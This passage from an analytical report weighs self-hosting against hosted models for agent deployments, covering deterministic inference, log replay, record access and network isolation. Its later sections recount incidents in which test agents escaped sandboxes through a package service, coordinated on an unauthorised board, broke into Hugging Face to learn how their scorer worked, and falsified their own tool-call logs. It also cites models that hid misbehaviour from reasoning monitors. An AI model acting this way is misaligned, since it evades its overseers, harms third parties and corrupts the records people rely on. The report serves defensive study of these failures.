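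The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower. Hatta (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, 2026) puts the slowdown at about 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. The SGLang developers then built a deterministic mode on the same idea (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025), and Hatta puts its slowdown at about 34 percent.

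Both figures may be too low for a busy server with a large model. Xin and colleagues tested two models, with 30 and 70 billion parameters, on four GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. If the shop's regression suite slowed down in proportion, a test that normally takes three and a half hours would take 10 to 36 hours on vLLM.

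Researchers greatly reduced the slowdown during 2026. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that runs differ because the engine switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that control the switching and locks them before the server starts. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal mode, so the same regression suite would take about four hours.

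Other systems leave most of the engine as it is. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the kernels always work on the same shapes, and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than with batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, checks it against a slower deterministic calculation and goes back when the two differ. The check slows only the requests that need an exact result, so the shop could, for example, use it for refunds and leave it off for questions about opening hours.

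A mode called "deterministic" doesn't necessarily cover everything an agent does. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores bit by bit while changing the batch, splitting the prompt differently and reusing earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed with one of its two attention kernels, but with the other it matched only 3 of 384 pairs in the test comparing reading text with generating it. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, both engines failed some comparisons in every category. Xin and colleagues describe the same two modes as batch-invariant, but they tested other models and versions.

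Qin and colleagues have a competing engine, also called Vosti, so they had some reason to look for failures. Their test is also stricter than most deployers need, because it counts differences too small to change any token. Still, the results mean a deployer should test its own model and settings before relying on the label. Vosti itself passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and software has checked mathematical proofs that it should pass them. It is faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and either engine's normal mode.

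Batch-invariant kernels don't help when the engineer repeats the run on a different type of GPU. This could easily happen to a deployer that rents its hardware, or to an outside auditor. Cooper and colleagues found that, without any correction, between 31 and 100 percent of the problems in each test gave different text on at least one pair of GPU types. Yuan and colleagues' 32-bit method reduced this to at most 0.5 percent. When Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in most of the model's calculations, only one problem in all twelve tests still gave different text. Their version was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method. They ran these comparisons only on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

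A deterministic mode helps in investigating a bad run only if it was on during that run. The shop doesn't know in advance which refund will go wrong, so it would have to accept the mode's overhead on every request that might matter. A small deployer may be able to reduce that overhead by handling one request at a time instead. At two minutes each, 100,000 requests would occupy the server for about 3,300 of the year's 8,760 hours, though customers would have to queue at busy times. The vLLM scores in Pape and colleagues' test suggest that the shop should check whether handling requests one at a time is enough to make runs repeatable.

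Security updates also make runs harder to repeat exactly, because a new engine version can add numbers in a different order. After each update, the shop can repeat older runs exactly only if it has kept the old software. It could keep a copy on a disconnected machine and use it only for investigations.

### Replaying a log and running the model again

Even if the shop's model gives identical output for identical input, the agent's run can still come out differently, because much of the input comes from outside the model. The customer's record may have changed since the first run, the order may now be outside the refund window, or another agent may have edited the same account.

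The easiest way for the engineer to deal with this is to replay the log without running the model, reading back each message, tool call and result in order. This shows what the agent did and what information it had at the time. It works just as well with a hosted model if the harness saved the record, so it adds nothing to D. But it can't show what the agent would have done if the refund policy had been worded more clearly.

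To find that out, the engineer has to run the model again. The harness must return the recorded result of each tool call without calling the real tool. Otherwise the agent would see today's customer record, and the rerun might send a second refund. The harness also has to restore the time, the agent's memory, and any random seed.

The current date can change a run's results even when the model and software are frozen. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 puts the date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone raised the share of problems whose results differed between GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points. The effect looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant.

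Recorded results also cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. If the model looks up a different order on the second run, the log has no result for it. The engineer must then stop or use a simulated shop, whose answers may not match the real one's. Any experiment that changes the agent's behaviour, including one that fixes the fault, will eventually have this problem.

Checking each step separately avoids much of this. The harness gives the model the recorded conversation up to each step and compares only the next reply with the recorded one, so a difference at one step doesn't carry into the next. If a run has 50 steps of 200 tokens each, and each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of flipping, the whole run has only a 37 percent chance of matching. Each step has a 98 percent chance, so about 49 of the 50 should match. The engineer can then examine the step where the agent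 approved the refund, even without a deterministic engine.

A hosted customer can do much the same with a pinned snapshot, as long as the provider still offers it, but can't control the batch or go back to the engine version of a month ago. Exact repetition is therefore an advantage of self-hosting, mainly for experiments and audits. An engineer who changes a single line of the prompt can be certain that any difference in the output comes from that line. An outside auditor with the same weights, software and recorded input can run the model and confirm that it produced the output in the log, without having to trust the operator.

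Exact repetition probably adds little to D for an ordinary wrong refund. If the policy document was ambiguous, the agent will make the same mistake often enough for the engineer to find it by running the case 20 times. Exact repetition is more useful for a fault that appears once in thousands of runs, because repeated attempts might never reproduce it.

### How often the agent fails

The shop can repeat a bad run to find out why it happened, but to learn how many other runs will fail the same way, it has to run the agent many times and count the failures. Forcing the runs to be deterministic can make that count misleading.

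*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model has many possible outputs, each with its own probability, and that a single fixed output hides most of them. It reports that tests with one deterministic run per prompt underestimate rare but dangerous behaviour, such as toxic answers and policy violations. When a deterministic model is in use, an attacker who finds a prompt that works can also rely on it working again.

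Suppose the agent would wrongly approve a certain kind of refund 3 percent of the time at its normal temperature. The shop tests it at a temperature of zero on a deterministic server, and the agent refuses. Repeating the test 100 times gives 100 identical refusals, which are no better evidence than one. At the normal temperature, 100 runs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong approval. Real customers also word their requests differently, and some wordings may lead even the deterministic agent to approve.

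This is a good argument against testing each case once, but a weaker one against deterministic engines. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from the accidental variation that batching causes. An engine can keep the sampling and remove the accidental variation by using a recorded random seed. Xin and colleagues did this with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and their sampled runs repeated bit for bit even when the batch changed. The shop could run its refund test with 100 different seeds, count the wrong approvals and then repeat any of those runs exactly.

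Joshi and colleagues would rather have developers aim for stable probabilities, or for answers that keep the same meaning even if the wording changes. Either is closer to what the shop's customers need than identical text, because they care whether the decision follows the policy, not whether the agent writes "I'm sorry" or "Unfortunately".

Determinism can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. On a fully deterministic server with fixed inputs and a fixed seed, even an agent that approves the same wrong refund every time would get the maximum score on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure.

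## What complete local records reveal

Engineers usually start an investigation with the records of the bad run, whether or not they can repeat the run. A deployer that writes its own harness can save a full trace, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results, even if the model runs on a provider's servers. Whoever runs the weights can also save the model's full written reasoning, its token probabilities, its internal activations and the state of the engine. Self-hosting raises D, the losses avoided through better diagnosis, only if these extra records help someone find a fault that the trace doesn't reveal.

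### What each deployer can record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the main providers withhold the original text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models return no readable reasoning by default. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, so the customer can include it in the next request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with optional summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens used. Google also offers summaries, according to *Gemini thinking*.

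Anthropic's reason is to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that serve these open-weight models to return the raw reasoning by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer this.

Parts of a long conversation can also become unreadable. Mozilla AI, which is building open-source software for managing models, notes in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* that OpenAI can condense a conversation into an encrypted item that customers can store and send back but not inspect. An agent near the end of a long job may then work from a history that its deployer can't read. The deployer can manage the history in its own harness instead, though the agent may perform worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose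 from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with condensed history and hidden reasoning carried over between turns.

Token probabilities are also scarce. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers not to request them unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

A deployer can get both records without self-hosting. Fireworks AI returns the reasoning text of the open models it serves, and LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, documents a setting that returns the top token probabilities from the same service.

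Internal activations are the numbers a model computes in each of its layers as it processes a token, and no API customer gets them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so at two bytes per number, saving them takes about 262 kilobytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a run of 50,000 tokens. But a self-hoster doesn't have to save them during the run, because the same weights and the exact tokens are enough to compute them again later, apart from small rounding differences.

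| Record | Provider's API | Rented open-weight endpoint | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, tool calls and results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full reasoning text | No; a summary at most from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | On some hosts | Yes, if the model writes any |
| Token probabilities | In OpenAI's GPT-6 family, only on some models with reasoning off | On some hosts | Yes |
| Internal activations | No | No | Yes |
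| Raw output before parsing, and the engine's exact state | No | Usually not | Yes |

### An agent deletes the wrong file

Suppose the shop has a second agent that tidies its file server every night. A folder contains the current order list, orders-2026, and a spare, orders-2026-copy. One night the agent deletes the current list instead of the spare.

| Question | Record that answers it | Available through a provider's API? |
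|---|---|---|
| Which file did the agent delete, and when? | Trace | Yes |
| Did it see both files first? | Trace | Yes |
| Did the instructions say which one to keep? | Trace | Yes |
| Did the delete tool remove the file the agent named? | Trace, plus the file server's own log | Yes |
| Why were its permissions broad enough? | Harness settings | Yes |
| What made the model choose that file? | Full reasoning text | Summary only |
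| Was it a close decision? | Token probabilities, or many reruns | Usually only by rerunning |
| Did the model write that name, or did the parser alter it? | Raw output | No |
| Has training changed the model's tendencies? | Tests of behaviour, plus activations | Tests only |

The first five answers will often be enough to find the problem without looking at the model's activations. If the file listing showed only one of the two files, the listing tool is at fault. If the instruction was to "remove duplicate order files" and nothing in the folder marked the original, the agent had to guess.

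The error is harder to explain when the agent names the wrong file despite a clear instruction and a correct listing. The full reasoning might contain a sentence such as "the copy has the later date, so it must be the current version," and the engineer could then tell the agent to ignore dates. From a summary, the engineer might learn only that the agent had identified a duplicate.

Token probabilities often don't show how close a model came to choosing a different file. If the model gave the two names 52 and 47 percent, the choice was nearly a coin toss, and the same situation will go wrong again. But a reasoning model has usually settled on a file before it writes the delete command, so the name in the command may have a probability close to 100 percent. Any close decision was made earlier, in the reasoning. A customer using a hosted model can roughly estimate how often it picks the wrong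 file by rerunning it 100 times from just before that reasoning began. If it picks the wrong file in 40 of the runs, the true rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent.

The parser, the software that converts the model's text into a tool call, is easy to overlook. The model may have written the right name and the parser may have cut off "-copy". A hosted customer receives only the converted call, so the mistake looks like the model's. Parser faults happen, as vLLM's trouble with Kimi K2 showed.

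Once the engineer finds a likely cause, they will want to change the instruction and run the agent again from just before the deletion. A self-hoster can make any edit it likes, but since August 2026 Anthropic has made this harder on some models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a customer that edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message gets an error if the request still includes reasoning produced after the edited part. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August on four other models, including Opus 5.5. The customer can remove the affected reasoning and continue, but the agent then chooses without some of the reasoning that preceded its mistake. On some models, an outside investigator with an unlinked account can't use the saved reasoning at all, because Anthropic's servers discard it.

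The shop can still prevent the next loss without knowing why this one happened. It can move deleted files to a folder where staff can restore them, or require a person to approve each deletion. Both measures work with any model. The extra records are most useful for faults that keep coming back although the trace looks normal, and I expect those to cause a minority of a shop's accidents.

### How far to trust written reasoning

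A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what it is doing. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model during training whenever a second model spotted misbehaviour in its reasoning. The first model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

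Other evidence supports keeping the reasoning text. Kaplan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. In 40 to 80 percent of its misaligned responses, bad reasoning came before an acceptable final answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed those cases. The text can suggest a cause, but an engineer should confirm it by changing that cause and rerunning the agent.

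### Changes that don't show in the answers

Kaplan's October 2026 experiment is the best argument here for access to activations, because he found a change inside a model that didn't show in its ordinary answers. He fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers, and he varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful.

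He then gave the models questions unrelated to medicine. In one group of 30 questions, each in six wordings, he asked whether the model would take resources or access that its task didn't need. Another model judged the replies, counting an answer as aligned only if the tested model declined the offer.

For the internal readings, Kaplan used published code to find a direction in a model's activations that separates responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from responses that don't. He then measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved along that direction at one layer. The table measures this movement from the same Qwen model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The last column gives each model's movement along the power-seeking direction as a share of the fully harmful version's movement.

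| Harmful share of training answers | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable change until 90 percent of the training answers were harmful. By then the internal reading had moved almost all the way. Medical questions gave a similar result. When 75 percent of the training answers were harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2 percent of new questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off.

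A little reasoning hid most of the change. At the 75 percent share, 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the fall, even though Kaplan usually cut the model off before it had finished. He checked whether the model was reaching a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then hiding it, and found that pattern in fewer than 2 percent of replies. He suggests that reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. Another possibility is that training on examples without reasoning mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first.

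The internal readings were sensitive but easy to misread. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading, although that model's answers did not become less aligned. Adding harmful content moved the reading further, but only by about half as much. On some traits, two training runs on the same data could differ by about 20 percent of the full shift. A deployer that looked at one reading without a comparison model could raise a false alarm.

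The results come from two models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Most of the training mixtures had only one training run. Kaplan used chat questions and caused the change on purpose, so he did not test agents that use tools or changes caused by providers' updates.

Much of what the activations revealed was also visible with reasoning switched off. That test requires a model that can answer without reasoning, but not access to the model's internals. Customers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra and, at most effort settings, on Claude Haiku 5.5. They can't do so on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and they can't inspect the activations of those two stronger models either.

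This kind of drift does not occur if a self-hoster never changes the model's weights. The experiment is relevant to self-hosters that fine-tune a model on their own support conversations or are considering a version someone else has fine-tuned. Even harmless data may weaken safeguards. After Llama was fine-tuned on correct medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, though Kaplan had not planned that comparison. He advises organisations to train a second model without the questionable data, test both with reasoning on and off, and keep every reply so they can apply a better scoring method later.

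Ordinary records also showed how often each model ran out of tokens before answering. The original Qwen almost never did, while the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30 percent of the questions. A deployer can't tell from this count whether a change is harmful, but monitoring it takes almost no effort.

### Reading the records

Records help only if someone reads them. If the shop's 100,000 traces a year take three minutes each, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Reading a random 1 percent would take 50 hours. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, that sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one case. Searching by action works better for known dangers. A program can pick out every deletion or every refund above $200 for a person to read.

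Language models can read traces too, but finding the cause of a failure is harder than finding the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models the logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they would probably do better now. The figures also don't measure how well a team of engineers would do with the same logs.

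Engineers with plenty of traces can find patterns in them. Stella Laurenzo detected the decline in Claude Code from ordinary session files, without access to the model or its server, so the extra records a self-hoster has were not necessary.

A provider can compare far more cases than a self-hosting operator can. Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes and unexpected behaviour helped it isolate three server faults in 2025, although its privacy controls slowed the work.

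Providers can also read the reasoning they withhold. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's checks cover an agent's reasoning and actions, including destructive changes such as the deleted file. The agent keeps working while the checks run, so the file could be gone before OpenAI stops the conversation. OpenAI warns that monitoring can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A self-hoster can build a similar monitor and make the agent wait for its result, but has to maintain the monitor.

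### Keeping the records intact and private

An agent that can delete files may be able to delete its own log. The harness should therefore send each entry to a machine that the agent can't reach. To make later tampering visible, each entry can include a checksum *h* computed from its own text and the previous checksum:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

Here *H* is the function that computes the checksum. If someone alters entry 40, its checksum and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could still recalculate every checksum, so the deployer should regularly give the latest one to an outsider for safekeeping. This matters more for a self-hoster, because no provider has an independent record of the requests.

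Complete records also create a privacy risk. The shop's traces contain names, addresses and complaints, and the reasoning may repeat them. Anthropic notes that encryption hides private details in Claude's reasoning when someone shares or leaks a transcript. A self-hoster that logs reasoning in plain text has to protect those logs. It can restrict who reads them, replace names with codes and delete old entries, but a trace without the customer's details may no longer be enough to repeat the run.

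The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds its own hiring agent can have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, even if it rents the model. The Act doesn't specifically require token probabilities or activations, so a good trace may well be enough.

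These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The shop's address and refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so how long to keep its traces depends mostly on data protection law and the shop's own judgement.

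## What network isolation prevents

A deployer that runs its own model can completely disconnect the agent from the outside world, which a provider's customer can't do. How much this adds to C, the containment term in the comparison of losses, depends on the kind of accident and whether the agent can do its job while disconnected.

### Three designs

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. If an agent is fully air-gapped, its model, harness, tools and data are all inside, and people carry in whatever it needs. The shop could isolate the agent that tidies its file server this way, but every computer that connects to the server would also have to be inside, so staff could no longer open files from home.

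A looser design keeps the model local and uses a firewall that blocks all connections except those on a short list. The shop might let its support agent reach only the payment company and the email service.

A provider's customer can build a similar setup by running the agent's tools in a sandbox with no network access. The harness stays outside the sandbox, sends the conversation to the provider and passes each tool call into the sandbox, so the only outside traffic is the calls to the model. The harness should also hold the provider's access key, so that code in the sandbox can't use it.

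Self-hosting removes only the connection to the model provider. A customer using a hosted model can put the same firewall around its agent's tools. If the support agent needs email and payments, the self-hosted version has two outside connections and the hosted version has three. The third connection matters for privacy because the provider receives everything the model reads. For this agent, C is mostly the harm that could result if the provider misused or lost that data.

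### Which accidents each design stops

| Accident | Air-gapped agent | Local model, short list of connections | Hosted model, tools in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends private data to a stranger | Prevents it | Prevents it, except through a permitted connection | Prevents it, if the provider's own online tools are off |
| Provider receives private data in the model's input | Prevents it | Prevents it | No protection |
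| Agent damages somebody else's system | Prevents it | Limits it to what the agent can reach through the list | Prevents it, if the provider's own online tools are off |
| Agent deletes or corrupts the deployer's data | No protection | No protection | Limits it to the files that the deployer puts in the sandbox |
| Agent runs out of control and uses up resources | Limits it to the deployer's machines | Limits it to the deployer's machines and any paid service on the list | The sandbox can cap computing, but model calls need a spending limit |

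The table assumes that each boundary holds. The sandbox's advantage on deleted data doesn't depend on where the model is hosted, since a self-hoster can add a sandbox to either of the other designs.

Even a short list of allowed destinations leaves gaps, because a firewall usually checks where a message is going, not its contents. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to send her another customer's address. If the agent obeys, the message leaves through the email service, which is on the list. The harness could stop it by allowing the agent to write only to the address on the account it is working on, which works equally well with a hosted model.

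An air gap would not have saved the shop's order list, because the agent had permission to delete files on the server and was on the same side of the gap. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have helped, but an air gap makes it slightly harder to keep one off-site, because somebody has to carry the copy out of the building.

A runaway agent that repeats a failed request every two seconds makes 43,200 requests in a day. At a hypothetical two cents each, a hosted customer without a spending limit would owe $864. A self-hoster would pay for little more than electricity, but the server may be too busy to do anything else. In both cases, a limit on the number of steps would end the loop within minutes.

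Wrong refunds, skipped identity checks and bad edits to customer records all happen inside the network boundary. If these errors cause most of the shop's losses, as seems likely, even a perfect air gap would not prevent most of the losses.

### Work that needs the network

The shop can't air-gap its support agent, because customers write to it over the internet. Staff could carry messages in and answers out once a day, but few customers would wait that long for an address change. An air gap suits work that arrives in batches and stays in the building, such as sorting scanned documents or searching an archive. Local copies of price lists and manuals can replace some online sources, but the agent will present outdated information as current until someone updates them.

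Isolation can also make a task impossible, and some agents respond badly to that. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI recounts an earlier case from training. On 8 May, an agent with blocked internet access was accidentally given a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive. The agent worked on the task at length and tried to get around the block.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the test that led to the July incident. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board came from that group. These models were unusually persistent, and an ordinary support model would probably give up much sooner. Still, a deployer that disconnects an agent should check that it can finish its tasks with what is available inside the isolated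 network, and give it an accepted way to report that it can't.

### Carrying updates across the gap

An air-gapped agent needs the same updates as any other. To install a new model, someone downloads the weights, tokenizer and template on a connected computer, compares their checksums with the publisher's, copies the files to a clean drive and computes the checksums again inside the isolated network. The transfer is rarely the hard part, since copying 60 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes ten minutes.

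A checksum published beside a file shows that the copy is complete, but an attacker who replaced the file could also have replaced the checksum. A digital signature is better evidence that the file is genuine, because forging one requires the publisher's private key. Neither shows that the software is safe or that the agent will behave as before. The deployer should therefore also scan the files and run the regression suite on a separate machine before copying them to the working one.

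Software packages can be harder to bring onto an isolated network than model weights. Most depend on other packages, and an installer on the isolated network stops at the first one that is missing. Building the whole container image outside and carrying it in as one file avoids this, but every later change then requires building and carrying in a new image. The graphics driver and the operating system need separate updates.

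If the shop carries in updates once a month, a security fix waits about 15 days on average. That is less dangerous than the same delay on a connected server, because outsiders can't reach the engine directly. But a malicious document that somebody carries in can still exploit unpatched software, and so can the agent. The drive can also bring in malicious software or take customer data out, so the shop would need a rule about who may use it and a way to wipe it between trips.

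Nobody can log in remotely to repair the system, and its alerts reach only people on site. If each monthly transfer takes a technician one day, transfers take 12 working days a year, not counting time spent fixing problems.

### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their own security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies held the model weights and kept the records. OpenAI also ran the whole test environment, so it had as much control as any self-hoster could have.

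OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and that OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. They could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages and had its own internet access to download them.

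This was a version of the second design, a local model with a short list of permitted connections, and the package service became the way out. OpenAI concludes that the lack of direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents can reach shared services that connect to other systems. Anyone who draws up a short list therefore has to find out what each permitted service can reach. For example, the server that runs the shop's customer database may fetch updates from the internet, even if the connection to the database looks purely internal.

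Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July, the agents accidentally took the package service down through heavy use. An air gap would not have prevented this, because it happened inside the boundary. The next day OpenAI found evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

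By 8 July agents had internet access again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where many self-hosters download model weights. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected its data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff back to their test, and on 20 July they matched credentials from the two investigations. The match came 12 days after the agents regained internet access and 55 days after they first had it.

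OpenAI had records and alerts throughout. According to OpenAI, the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its present monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI has since improved the monitoring, knowing what had happened.

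Shutting everything down also took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but they then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. It now requires two layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. It is also adding controls to stop agents from changing their own boundary. Two layers help most when they don't share a weakness. If each fails one time in 20 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 400. If a single mistake, such as a wrong setting copied to each layer, also disables both one time in 100, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 80.

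For an ordinary deployer, the incident is better evidence of how isolation can fail than of how often it will, because OpenAI had told capable models to attack software and had removed safeguards that its customers get. In preliminary tests afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt from its own products. Self-hosters don't get that harness and prompt with the weights, but they can write their own.

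### Anthropic finds connections it didn't know about

The OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

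Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment, and each company had misunderstood what the other had set up. Anthropic therefore had less control of the environment than OpenAI did, and many self-hosters who rent hardware or hire contractors are in a similar position.

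The false statement in the prompt made matters worse. A model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hold back when it comes across a real company's server. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. These are only three incidents, each in a different setting, so they don't allow a fair comparison between models. But a deployer shouldn't tell an agent that it is offline until somebody has tested the connection.

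The earliest of these cases dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review. Two of the three organisations hadn't detected anything before Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A small company could do all of these. For example, the shop could try to open an outside website from inside the sandbox every morning, and have the harness stop the agent if the page loads.

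*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR is also investigating, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

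Anthropic found the January incident more than six months after it happened. The AI Act's minimum retention period for high-risk systems is six months, and a deployer that deleted its traces at that point could not have found the incident so late.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI's records let outsiders work out much of what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. From these they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

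The agents' reasoning showed that many already had an answer that they thought the automated scorer would reject, and that they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This motive would have been much harder to see from a list of tool calls alone, and the agents could easily have appeared to be trying to steal the test's answers.

However, the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the order of events. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and together they covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Any deployer that writes its own harness can add the time to every entry, which takes a few bytes.

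Agents had also falsified some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls whose record didn't match what the agent had done. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, and Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs. Either way, the falsified calls are a good reason to keep the log out of the agent's reach.

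The volume of records was itself a problem. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The shop's records are far smaller, and a person could check the few runs that mattered.

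Hugging Face's investigation is the best evidence from these incidents in favour of running a model locally. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. No stolen credentials or attack data left its systems during this analysis.

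Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need one. The Internet Storm Center at SANS, a security training organisation, also warns in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* against assuming that investigation tools will work on real attack material. A company can follow this advice without self-hosting its everyday agent. The shop could keep its support agent on a provider's model and have an open model ready on a separate machine for investigations, where being a few months behind the best models would matter much less.

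## Which deployers obtain the benefits

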